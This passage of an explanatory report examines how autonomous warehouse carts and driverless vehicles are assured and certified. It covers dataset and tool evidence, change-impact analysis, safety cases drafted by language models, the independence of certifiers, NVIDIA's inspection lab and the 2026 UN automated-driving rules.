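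In the 2026 paper on automation features, Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement for software that checks whether a car is inside its operating domain. The software must be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five results a second, it would produce 180,000 results in ten hours, so 99 per cent accuracy would allow up to 1,800 errors, while the second limit allows only one. The example is only a proof of concept, but it shows that a test report giving only the accuracy figure could look satisfactory even if the software failed the second limit.

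### Models and data that the auditor cannot see

The cart's maker might buy a foundation model, a large general-purpose model already trained on a huge collection of data, and adjust it with warehouse pictures instead of training a detector from scratch. The detector in Hawkins's example also starts from an existing model, built for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. An auditor would want to know what data the truck model was trained on and whether it included any of the test pictures.

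A supplier may refuse to say what data its model was trained on. Researchers have proposed "membership inference" tests, which try to work out from a model's responses whether it trained on particular data. A cart maker can rule out leakage more dependably by obtaining a fixed copy of the model, recording its hash and the date, and testing it only on pictures filmed afterwards, which the supplier cannot have trained on. This doesn't reveal which kinds of people or clothing were missing from the supplier's data, so the maker's own tests have to cover people and clothing more thoroughly. A model that the supplier runs remotely and can update without notice is a poor choice for a safety function, because the maker cannot show which version it tested.

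Warehouse video belongs to customers and shows their staff, so the maker may be unable to give it to the auditor. The auditor can instead inspect it on the maker's premises or ask an independent laboratory to do so. Blurring faces protects privacy but makes the pictures differ from the sharp ones the cart's camera will capture, so the maker should record which pictures it altered and how. If a worker later has a video deleted, the maker can no longer recreate that dataset exactly, so it should record the deletion and repeat any test that relied on the video.

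### Code written by AI tools

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the way a team uses it. A compiler can introduce an error into the software, and a test tool can miss one. For example, a script that skips damaged files might report that the detector passed every test after running only nine-tenths of them. An auditor can check such a script by giving it a dataset with known faults. One test case in Abbaspour and colleagues' dataset paper uses a dataset of 11,000 images, only 9,500 of which have labels, and a sound tool should reject that dataset.

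An AI coding assistant is harder to qualify because it may write different code when an engineer repeats the same request, and its supplier may replace the underlying model. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods.

Checking the code therefore makes more sense than trying to qualify the assistant. The maker can record the assistant's version and the request, name the engineer who reviewed the result, and check the code with conventional tests and analysis tools, or with formal proofs where possible. The tests should not come from the same assistant. For example, the assistant might measure the 4 m from the cart's camera when the requirement means from the front bumper, which is 40 cm closer to the worker. If it also writes the test, the test will probably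 contain the same mistake, and the code will pass.

Better methods are still in development. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes a European project whose more than 50 partners hope AI will eventually support up to 80 per cent of engineering tasks. Fraunhofer IESE is studying how AI could link safety cases to other engineering records, and how engineers can review and correct the AI's output. Review may well become the bottleneck, because an engineer with five times as much code to check would have no more time to check it.

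### Logs that the developer could edit

Most of these records sit on the developer's own computers, where an engineer under pressure could change a failed test to a pass or backdate a review. One protection is to include the hash of each log entry in the next entry, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. The developer could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as the assessor.

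This exposes later changes but not entries that were false from the start, so an auditor needs other records to catch those. If the warehouse's incident book lists 14 near misses and the maker's log lists 11, the auditor should ask about the other three.

Auditors can also examine the organisation that keeps the records. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework* recommends that the authority approving an automated vehicle audit the manufacturer's safety management system before approval and periodically during deployment. The periodic audits can show whether staff still read field reports a year after launch.

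### Requirements and recommendations

Commercial guides to ISO/PAS 8800 often mix its requirements with their own advice. LHP, an engineering firm, writes that every dataset "must be version-controlled". Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip company Qualcomm, also present explicit versioning as part of the specification. Hawkins's list of requirements includes dataset management and traceability but does not mention version control by name. Version control is still sound advice, because an auditor can't trace a test to a dataset that has changed without a record.

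Visage Technologies' *What ISO/PAS 8800 Means for AI Safety in Autonomous Industrial Vehicles* recommends ISO/PAS 8800 for industrial machines, which are outside its scope. The consultancy Critical Systems Labs more cautiously suggests that other industries could use it as an interim measure.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Trace dataset requirements to safety requirements | ISO/PAS 8800 requirement |
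| Give every test of an AI component pass and fail criteria | ISO/PAS 8800 requirement |
| Approve a modified AI system again before release | ISO/PAS 8800 requirement |
| Hide verification data from developers, and log how | AMLAS requirement |
| Record the simulator's configuration | Advice in an AMLAS note |
| Put every dataset under version control | Recommendation from LHP |
| Audit the manufacturer's safety management periodically | Recommendation from TRL |
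| Use ISO/PAS 8800 for industrial vehicles | Recommendation from Visage Technologies |

AMLAS is voluntary guidance, so its requirements apply only to teams that claim to have followed it. A warehouse operator who wants any of these records should require them in the purchase contract before the maker starts training the model. The maker can reconstruct some missing paperwork later, but it can't withhold test pictures from developers once they have used them.

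## Whether the work scales to new sites, updates and robot models

One engineer can keep records like these for one cart in one warehouse. The workload becomes a problem when the maker has carts in fifty buildings and updates their software every two weeks, because each claim then needs evidence for every building and every version. Developers who call a method scalable usually mean that they can reuse most of the earlier work. Whether they can reuse it safely depends on whether they are adding sites, software updates or robot models.

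### Four kinds of growth

| Growth | What it reopens in the cart's safety case | What usually stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| More identical carts at one site | Claims about traffic, such as two carts meeting at a door, and the total risk to workers | Braking trials, detection trials, failure analysis |
| More sites | The walking speed in A1, detection in the new lighting, braking on the new floor, the doors | Failure analysis, laboratory tests of the sensors |
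| More releases | Every claim whose evidence came from software that has changed | Evidence about the hardware and the building |
| More robot types | Nearly everything, starting with the hazard list | Company procedures, tool qualification, parts of the argument's layout |

Extra copies of the same cart share a design and its evidence, but each copy adds risk. Two carts make only one pair that can get in each other's way, while 20 carts make 190 pairs. Twenty carts also have about 20 times as many dangerous failures as one, so if a site limits total injuries per year instead of injuries per cart, the limit becomes harder to meet as carts are added.

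### 26,000 reviews or 832

Suppose the cart's safety case contains 200 items of evidence, the maker serves 5 sites, and it releases software 26 times a year. If reviewers check every item at every site after every release, they do 200 × 5 × 26 = 26,000 item reviews a year.

Now suppose 170 of the items are the same at every site and the other 30 differ by site. The maker has 170 + 5 × 30 = 320 separate items. If each release affects a tenth of them, reviewers check 32 items per release, or 832 a year.

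About 70 per cent of this saving comes from sharing evidence between sites, which would cut the total to 8,320 reviews even if reviewers checked all 320 items after every release. The rest comes from change-impact analysis, in which engineers work out what a modification affects. If each review takes an hour, this analysis reduces the staff needed from about five full-time reviewers to one working half-time.

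IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, requires change impact analysis. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) explains that developers must determine which software modules a change affects and which earlier safety activities they have to repeat. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) points out that a change's effects may not be obvious and that developers traditionally look for them by hand.

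Small errors in the analysis can build up. If each release affects 34 items but the engineers identify only 32, the other two will describe an older version of the cart, although their links and signatures will still look fine. If each later release has a one-in-ten chance of prompting a review of any given item, an outdated item will wait about ten releases, or 20 weeks, before anyone looks at it. At any time, about 20 of the 320 items will be out of date. If the engineers overlook the same kind of item every time, nobody will ever correct it.

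Two complete reviews a year would limit the damage and raise the total to 1,408 reviews, still only about a twentieth of 26,000.

Engineers can also be too cautious. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey that found impact analyses tended to be too pessimistic. If the cart's engineers marked half of the items as affected each time, reviewers would have to do 4,160 checks, five times as many as planned.

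### Choosing tests after an update

Even vehicle makers with large test departments release faulty updates. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) mention a Jeep update that caused vehicles to lose drive power. They looked for a way to choose which tests to repeat after an update, using a simulated range of seven vehicles, 22 driving scenarios and two driver-assistance functions. Running all 224 tests takes about 59 hours.

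Their method ranks each test by how close the vehicle came, before the update, to breaking a requirement. If a car must stay at least 20 m behind the one in front, a test where the gap shrank to 21 m comes before one where it never fell below 60 m. The method can also skip some vehicles that behave much like one already selected.

Across five updates, running only the selected tests saved about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8 per cent of the tests that revealed a failure. For some updates, the method saved up to about 4 hours and found 95.6 per cent. Saving a few hours does not justify missing a fifth of the failing tests for a safety function. The ranking is more useful than the selection, because a team that runs all the tests in ranked order skips none and will probably see the failures sooner. Bombarda and colleagues found that the method works best for small updates and for vehicles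 that behave alike, so a cart maker should not rely on it after replacing a detector.

### Patterns and modules

Engineers can reuse a safety argument pattern instead of designing the same argument again. For the cart, one line might read "the cart detects [kind of person] at [distance] in [lighting] at [site]", and the team at each new warehouse would fill in the blanks and attach its own trial results. The upper levels of the Open Autonomy framework are a large pattern of this kind. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses spreadsheets as templates for a safety case that may have more than 150 parts, and software draws the diagrams from them. Its case study is a driving system from the British company Wayve.

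For some patterns, engineers can write a condition that software checks. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern for splitting a claim about a set into claims about its parts. The split is valid only if the parts cover the whole set. A tool could check this condition and reject an argument that divides the warehouse into rooms but leaves out the doorways, as long as the doorways are on the map.

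Modules also save work. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *ACCESS* that GSN lets engineers put each component's argument in its own module and connect modules with a "contract". The cart's brake module might contain the claim that the cart slows at 2 m/s² or more if the floor is dry and the load is under 300 kg. Each site's module would use that claim and show that the site's floor and loads meet those conditions. If the maker changes the brake pads and the claim still holds, the site modules need no new argument about braking.

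### The sixth warehouse has a ramp

Reused evidence can bring an unstated assumption with it. Suppose the first five warehouses had level floors, so nobody thought to write "level" in the brake module's conditions. The sixth has a ramp with a 5 per cent slope. On the way down, gravity takes about 0.5 m/s² off the cart's braking rate:

- Distance the cart travels before stopping: 0.6 m while reacting and 1.32 m while braking
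- Distance a person walks towards it in those 1.62 s: 2.44 m
- Required detection distance: 4.36 m

The detection claim, G2, covers a range of only 4 m. The engineer at the sixth site could confirm that the floor is dry and the load is light, reuse five years of accurate braking reports, and still approve a cart that cannot stop in time.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports a similar limit in ASUMI, a robot project for mining safety. The project had laboratory tests and realistic test environments but still needed stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions.

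Supporters of modular cases can reply that an engineer writing a new case from scratch might also have forgotten the slope. Once somebody notices it, the maker can add "level floor" to the brake module, and every site will have to respond. This is an advantage over six separate documents, but it doesn't help the first site with a ramp. Braking trials on the steepest and smoothest parts of each new floor would take a morning and could expose the problem before anyone had thought to write it down.

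### One case for a thousand variants

If the cart has ten optional features, such as a taller rack or a second scanner, customers can order up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Murphy and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a separate case for every product in a large range, so they build one case and label its parts with the options they apply to. Software can then extract the case for any version and, after a design change, identify which versions need new evidence.

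They used a proof assistant to check that working on the whole product range gives the same answer as working on each product separately, and demonstrated the approach on a range of medical devices. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) applied the same idea to impact analysis, which it describes as intractable in most cases if engineers have to repeat it for each product.

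The proof doesn't show that the labels are correct. If an engineer marks the detection claim as independent of the taller rack, but the rack blocks part of the camera's view, the mistake could affect all 512 versions with that rack. Labels also help less with a new type of robot. The cart's argument relies on stopping being safe, which may not be true of a walking robot, so the argument can't be extended to one just by adding an option.

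### Linking the argument to engineering files

Wei and colleagues propose ACCESS, a method that links each part of the safety case to the engineering files it relies on. Their tool, ACME, uses an international standard data format for assurance cases. Engineers attach rules to the linked files, such as a limit on a calculated failure rate. When a file changes, ACME can rerun the rules and trace the effects to the claims.

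Wei and colleagues timed three engineers with similar expertise as they developed two robot subsystems and their safety cases. Each engineer used a different set of tools:

| Subsystem | Text documents | Modelling tools without ACME | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 505 min | 262 min | 87 min |
| Navigation | 1,143 min | 502 min | 105 min |

The engineer using ACME needed only 18 minutes longer for the navigation unit than for the power supply, although the navigation unit's safety case had more than twice as many elements. One would hope for this pattern from a scalable method. For the power supply, two of the seven steps took 380 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with ACME. But one engineer used ACME and another worked by hand, so we cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the person. The comparison also recorded only time and the number of elements, so it does not show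 whether the arguments produced faster were equally sound.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. ACME evaluated the largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, in about 4 seconds. It took 48 seconds on copies totalling several million elements, and ran out of memory on a set about a hundred times larger. A rule can instantly confirm that a detection report exists and gives a figure above 99 per cent, but a person still has to object that only two people crouched in the tests.

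### A nuclear inspection robot

Continuous assurance means keeping the safety case valid during design, while the robot is in use and after each change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, states that the argument should always remain valid after deployment. It names field data as the main reason to revise an argument, along with new laws, standards and safety mechanisms.

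*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes how engineers could keep an assurance case up to date for a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. They would attach monitors and an estimate of the cost of new evidence to the claims in the case. If a monitor detected a broken assumption, software would reopen the claim. After an update, the engineers would sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and start with those that mattered most for safety or were cheapest to repair.

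The researchers have automated one part of this plan. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plugin runs the probabilistic model checker PRISM, reads the results and generates a new GSN argument, with one sub-goal for each property. Engineers still have to link the results from RoboChart by hand. They also add the monitor details and cost estimates by hand after the plugin generates the argument, so an assessor should ask what happens to those additions when the plugin runs again.

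The robot was an illustrative scenario, and the tests were checks on models of it, such as whether the safety controller could get stuck and whether it changed speed correctly. The monitoring and update phases remain future work, and the study did not measure how much time the plugin saves.

One of the properties also shows why somebody needs to read what the software regenerates. It is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode, but the formula requires only that the two coincide at some point in the mission. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the next nine would pass, and the plugin would produce a well-structured argument from that result after every update.

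Wei and colleagues came closer to operational use, with software that re-evaluated the case for an underwater vehicle every 50 milliseconds. It used simulated sensor data and checked that each reading was within a permitted range. For obstacles, the range extended to 50 m in each horizontal direction. This check would catch a reading of 80 m, but not a reading of 7 m when the obstacle was 5 m away.

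### Safety cases drafted by language models

Language models could save more typing than any template, which is attractive because safety cases can be very long. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, cites an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to about 400 other documents. In an early experiment for the same work, at York University in Canada, Sivakumar asked GPT-4 to recreate three published safety cases. The drafts were moderately accurate and close in meaning to the originals.

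A year later, Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, wrote a safety case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move. They then asked GPT-4o to recreate it, five times with a pattern, an example and expert information about the system, and five times without them. On each measure below, 1 would be a perfect match:

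| Average score | With expert material | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The expert material included information that the researchers had produced while writing the case by hand, so the better scores came after people had done much of the difficult work. Newer models would probably do better without so much help, but similarity to the handwritten case would still be a poor test. "The cart detects a crouching person at 4 m" and the same sentence with 2.5 m are almost identical, but one may be true and the other false. The handwritten case was also an imperfect reference, because Baidu's engineers had not reviewed it and the researchers assumed that tests of the component had revealed no erroneous behaviour. They also left out change-impact analysis because they had no driving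 data, so the experiment provides little evidence about updates.

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic trial, in which a language model searched a company's own documents before writing 70 assurance cases about the cybersecurity of a wildfire detection system. Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86.2 per cent) cited a source. The other 49 may be the most useful output, because they point to documents the company might need to write. Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge that a citation shows where a statement came from but doesn't establish that it is correct.

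They also trained a smaller model to check whether the evidence supported each claim. It reached 88 per cent accuracy on an independent auditor's records, but that test had only 24 examples, of which it got 21 right. The product's owner, who was also a co-author, reviewed a sample of the checker's answers and judged only 42 per cent technically correct. The best version scored 50 per cent. A reviewer could use such a checker to find claims with weak support, but could not rely on it to approve claims.

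Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 earlier works for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and concluded that none had demonstrated that language models produce or assess these arguments effectively. Several studies tested whether a model could reproduce published examples, which it might have seen in training. The review predates the 2026 trial, but its point about effort still applies. Most of the effort in a safety case is thinking, and Graydon and Lehman doubt that saving some typing is worth a risk to safety.

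Institutes already offer such tools for robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots* describes generative AI that helps engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements and plan tests, then compiles the documents into a safety case. The German institute says human expertise is indispensable and promises lower costs, but gives no figures for the savings.

### Drafts that arrive faster than reviewers can check them

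Suppose a new site has 30 items, each of which takes two hours to write and 40 minutes to review, for a total of 80 hours. If a language model writes them in a few minutes, only the 20 hours of review remain, a saving of three-quarters. If reviewers need twice as long because they did not write the text and can't ask its author what it means, review takes 40 hours and the saving drops to half. A manager who has seen the draft appear in minutes may allow only five hours for review.

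*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes time pressure as one of four dangers of using an AI draft. The others are that the draft limits which hazards engineers think of, that checking it leaves less time to look for new ones, and that engineers doubt their own findings when the AI did not mention them. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 60 per cent of the cart's hazards and the AI finds 40 per cent. If each of the four effects cuts the engineer's chance of finding a hazard by a fifth, that chance falls to about 25 per cent. Together, the engineer and the AI then find 55 per cent, less than the engineer would have found alone.

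These figures are invented, and Siddique's theoretical model still needs an experimental test, but it suggests a simple remedy. If the engineer and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, they find 76 per cent in the same example, assuming that their findings are independent. Siddique also suggests letting the engineer finish a list before asking the AI for gaps, or using the AI only for formatting and cross-references. Any of these would preserve some of the benefit of the effort itself. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) suggests that people may produce good cases because they have to struggle.

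Supporters of automation can fairly say that people also copy old safety cases without thinking, and that an AI doesn't get bored with long documents. Reviewers could test this by planting errors in human-written and AI-written drafts and comparing how many they catch per hour in each.

### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published measured savings in cost or time for safety cases at industrial scale, although Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim to reduce certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent. The best timings come from Wei and colleagues' three engineers and from Yan and colleagues' four small robot models. Bombarda and colleagues measured hours of simulation, which cost much less than hours of an assessor's time.

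The cart's maker could collect better evidence itself. For four releases, it could run a complete review alongside the partial one and record the hours for both. In each release, reviewers would check the 288 items that the impact analysis had left out, or 1,152 in all. If none were outdated, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of outdated items at about 0.26 per cent, which still allows three overlooked items in every four releases. The trial would add more reviews than the 832 planned for the whole year, but the maker would need to repeat it only when it changed its analysis method.

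## What certificates and accredited assessments establish

A warehouse operator buying the cart is unlikely to read 320 items of evidence. More often, the operator asks whether somebody independent has approved the cart, and the maker sends a certificate with a well-known logo. The small print matters more than the logo, and should identify what the assessor examined and which requirements the examined item had to meet.

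### Who does what

Standards bodies such as ISO and BSI write the requirements. Inspection and certification bodies such as TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions examine products against them, and some also act as notified bodies under EU machinery law. Accreditation bodies examine the inspectors and certifiers, and regulators decide what companies may sell or use.

Some organisations do more than one of these jobs. BSI, for example, publishes standards and assesses companies against them. Elsewhere, no official body examines the product before sale. American vehicle makers certify their own compliance with federal standards, which do not explicitly address fully driverless vehicles, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains. Individual states decide whether such vehicles may operate.

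A laboratory's accreditation is weak evidence about any one robot it inspects. Suppose an accreditor watches five of the laboratory's inspections and finds all five competent. A laboratory that did 45 per cent of its inspections incompetently would still pass this check about one time in 20. Accreditors also review procedures and staff qualifications, but they don't recheck the laboratory's verdict on each robot.

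### Inspecting a cart and certifying a cart

The international standard ISO/IEC 17020 sets rules for inspection bodies, which examine a particular item, design or process and report whether it meets requirements. ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for bodies that certify products. After the certifier evaluates a product, someone who took no part in the evaluation uses the results to decide whether to certify it. If the maker is allowed to keep putting the certifier's mark on new products, the certifier has to keep checking them.

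Suppose an inspector examines one cart in June and finds that it stops before reaching the test cylinder. In July the maker switches to cheaper brake pads. The inspection report is still correct about the June cart, but someone who buys a cart in August can't rely on it. A certifier that visits the factory might notice the new pads, and the maker has to report changes that could affect the certificate.

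The standards also differ on independence. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 may not design, make or distribute the products it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows three types of inspection body. A Type A body is independent of everyone who makes, sells or uses the items it inspects. A Type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to. A Type C body may belong to a company that designs or supplies the items, and may also inspect for outside customers, if the company keeps inspection separate from design and supply.

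### Reading the plans and testing a specimen

In a concept review, the assessor examines what the developer intends to build. For the cart, the assessor would review the hazard log, the calculation that gives 3.55 m and the plan for the detection trials. A good assessor might ask why A1 assumes that nobody runs. But the assessor could not discover that the detector misses people in dark overalls, because the developer would not yet have run the trials.

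In an EC type examination under the Machinery Directive, which applies until January 2027, a notified body studies the technical file and examines and tests a specimen machine. It issues a certificate for that type if the type meets the directive's requirements. The maker then declares that its machines comply and applies the CE mark itself.

The specimen is one cart running one version of the software. The directive requires the certificate to be reviewed every five years, and a maker with monthly releases would produce 60 versions in that time. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* notes that software updates change a system's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. The directive does require the maker to tell the notified body about changes to the approved type, but the certificate then depends on the maker's impact analysis correctly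 identifying which updates matter.

### Four assessments of driverless vehicles

BSI's assessment of Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, is no longer current, but its public description is the most detailed of the four. Oxbotica says the assessment had two stages over six months. BSI reviewed the whole safety case, visited the company's premises and finished at a live trial in Birmingham. It used PAS 1881 (safety cases for trials), PAS 1883 (how to describe an operating domain) and the British government's code of practice for trials as its criteria. The research company TRL was the independent observer, although it was also a partner in the project that ran the trial. The outcome applied to trials and testing, not to a finished product.

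The other three assessments concern terminal tractors, which move trailers around ports and depots. In July 2025 TÜV SÜD (2025) announced that it had assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept for a driverless tractor from Fernride, a Munich company. The assessment covered the hazard and risk analysis, the safety functions under ISO 13849, the validation strategy and the protection against tampering. The first driverless runs at a port terminal were still in preparation. TÜV SÜD accurately describes the assessment as an intermediate step towards the CE mark.

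A month later the American company Outrider announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its tractor's safety system under TÜV SÜD's own "AV Conformity Framework". Osborne (2025), in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment*, reports that the system has 14 mechanisms for responding to more than 200,000 hazards. That total probably counts combinations of circumstances. Ten features of the cart's warehouse gave 59,049 combinations, so Outrider's figure may depend more on how finely its engineers divided the scenarios than on how thoroughly they searched for hazards.

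The Swiss company Embotech announced the most demanding kind of assessment, an EC type examination, in 2026. According to EVMagz, which relies on the company's account, TÜV SÜD's certificate covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity. It allows a tractor to work without a driver in gated places such as ports and industrial yards. The tractor has one software path that uses AI to drive and a "deterministic safety path" that guards against the AI's mistakes. This arrangement is close to the Simplex design and probably made the assessor's work easier. The certificate may therefore depend mostly on the simpler path and be weak evidence that the AI drives well.

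| Developer | What the assessor examined | Criteria | Main limit | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxbotica | Safety case, premises and a live trial | PAS 1881, PAS 1883, British code of practice | Trials and testing only | Oxbotica |
| Fernride | Safety and cybersecurity concept | Machinery Directive, with ISO 13849 and IEC 62443 | Driverless runs had not begun | TÜV SÜD |
| Outrider | Safety system | TÜV SÜD's own framework | The assessor chose the criteria | Company's claims, in Osborne |
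| Embotech | The tractor, its sensors, computing and fail-safes | Machinery safety law and standards | Gated industrial sites | Company's claims, in EVMagz |

The only public accounts of the Oxbotica, Outrider and Embotech assessments come from the developers. TÜV SÜD published its own account of the Fernride assessment, but a press release is no substitute for the assessment report. None of the four accounts mentions a failed test, a finding the developer had to correct or a condition the assessor imposed. Six months of scrutiny very likely produced at least one of these.

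Embotech also cites more than 500,000 autonomous vehicle operations. Even if nobody was hurt in any of them, the rule of three would support only a rate of at most 6 harmful events per million operations. At that rate, a port with 1,000 operations a day could have about two such events a year. Some of the operations may also have involved Embotech's other product, which relies on equipment installed around the site, whereas the tractor carries its own sensors.

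None of these accounts reports a judgement on whether the developer's method was systematic, auditable or scalable. BSI came closest to testing auditability, because it examined the documents and then the trial they described. Nobody reports giving two teams the same vehicle to see whether they found the same hazards, or measuring how the hours of assurance work changed as sites were added. Developers who cite one of these assessments as proof that their method is scalable are therefore claiming more than the assessor examined.

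### Assessors who write the criteria or advise the developer

An assessor's own framework can be stricter than the law, and it can fill a gap while standards committees are still working. TÜV SÜD also offers a voluntary test mark for AI products, based on its own test programmes for each application. One example it gives is mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory. The things it considers include robustness, functional safety, energy efficiency and data processing. A buyer who sees such a mark on the cart should ask for the test programme to find out whether the tests covered crouching workers or mainly measured battery life.

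A different problem arises when an assessor also advises the developer. TÜV SÜD says it always assesses complex safety architectures in close consultation with developers and contributes expertise early, for example in risk analysis and in choosing performance levels. It also planned to give Fernride technical support during the port trials while checking that the company complied with the rules.

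Contacting an assessor early is often sensible, since it is far cheaper to move a sensor on a drawing than on a finished tractor. But suppose an assessor helps the cart's maker settle on PL d, and a colleague later visits a narrow aisle and sees that the function needs PL e. The colleague then has to tell a paying client that the assessment firm's advice was wrong. The rules allow certifiers to explain requirements and findings, but not to design the client's solution. The Fernride announcement doesn't make clear exactly how TÜV SÜD separated the two, so a buyer could ask who advised the developer and who will make the final decision.

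### NVIDIA's inspection lab

Independence is a bigger concern when the assessor belongs to a supplier. On 22 June 2026 the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, announced that it had accredited the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to ISO/IEC 17020. According to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), this is ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, or AI that controls machines. The lab evaluates systems for companies that build with Halos, NVIDIA's safety package of computers and software. These evaluations are meant as a foundation for later certification.

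Agility Robotics plans to use the lab for Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. According to NVIDIA's announcement, reprinted in Tech Briefs, the two companies will check Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 before final third-party certification. The companies also name ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that sets no requirements a robot could pass or fail.

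*CertX and SGS join NVIDIA's robotics safety program* (2026), from the Swiss investment-promotion agency GGBA, lists six certification bodies that recognise the lab as part of their own process: CertX, SGS, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions and exida. SGS bought CertX in December 2024, so the six belong to five separate groups. GGBA doesn't explain what recognition involves. A certifier might accept the lab's results in place of its own tests, or only read them as background.

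Suppose the lab finds 70 per cent of the flaws in a robot and the certifier, working independently, also finds 70 per cent. Of 100 flaws, about 9 would get past both. If the certifier accepted the lab's results for half of the robot, about 20 would get through, and if it accepted all of them, 30 would.

NVIDIA has a conflict of interest. Agility is building NVIDIA's computer and safety software into the system that detects people near Digit, so NVIDIA's lab will help check a safety function that depends on NVIDIA's own products. Its inspectors could be very good at noticing that a customer has connected a camera wrongly, but they might be slower to conclude that the platform itself delivers images too late, because that finding would affect every customer and embarrass their employer. Such a fault would also be present in many robots at once.

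There is a reasonable case for the lab. Its inspectors probably understand the platform better than an outside certifier could, and a robot that injures someone would damage NVIDIA too. The lab also doesn't issue the final certificate. A small robot maker may get better advice there than it could afford elsewhere, and go to the certifier with fewer basic mistakes.

ISO/IEC 17020 also requires an inspection body to keep identifying risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. The body may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results. In a Type C body, the person who inspects an item may not be the person who designed or made it. These rules would stop an NVIDIA engineer from approving her own code, but they would allow the inspector and the engineer to have the same employer. Neither ANSI's announcement nor ANAB (2026) states which type the lab is, and a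 buyer should ask, because Type A and Type C bodies differ greatly in how independent they must be.

The accreditation announcements could have been more detached from NVIDIA's marketing. ANSI's version repeats NVIDIA's description of Halos as "the industry's first comprehensive functional safety system" for robotics, and ANSI's chief executive praises the lab's impartiality in NVIDIA's product launch. ANAB's version describes the product more neutrally. This distance matters because an accreditor's value depends mostly on its impartiality, though the announcements don't show that the accreditation was lax.

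### A certifier's digital tools

TÜV SÜD is also working with NVIDIA's technology on its own certification process. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture presented a concept called the "Physical AI Safety Suite", according to a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026). The suite would use simulation, AI agents and digital twins (detailed computer models of a real site) to assess the layout of a factory or warehouse, the operation of its robot fleet, and the safety of each robot's work.

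TÜV SÜD expects the digital process to let factories start production up to 30 per cent earlier. This is a forecast for a concept, and "up to" includes the possibility of no saving at all. Suppose a new warehouse takes 50 weeks from design to opening, including 10 for certification. Abolishing certification would shorten that time by only 20 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, the suite would also have to shorten other work, such as planning the layout or fixing mistakes that engineers now discover on site.

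Assessing the layout and the fleet as well as the robot is a good idea, since many of the cart's hazards come from doors, ramps and other carts. TÜV SÜD would remain responsible for independent assessment and certification, but it would be judging results from a tool that it had helped to develop and would have a commercial reason to trust. Someone other than TÜV SÜD should therefore check the simulation against a real warehouse.

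### The UN rules for automated vehicles

Road regulators have chosen a broader set of checks. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving: a draft that should become UN Regulation 185, and Global Technical Regulation 26. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft is for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries such as the United States and Canada can choose to turn into national rules.

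The regulation was not yet law in early December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object, and the regulation is rejected only if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The rules have four main parts:

- *A safety case.* This has to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it, depending on the country.
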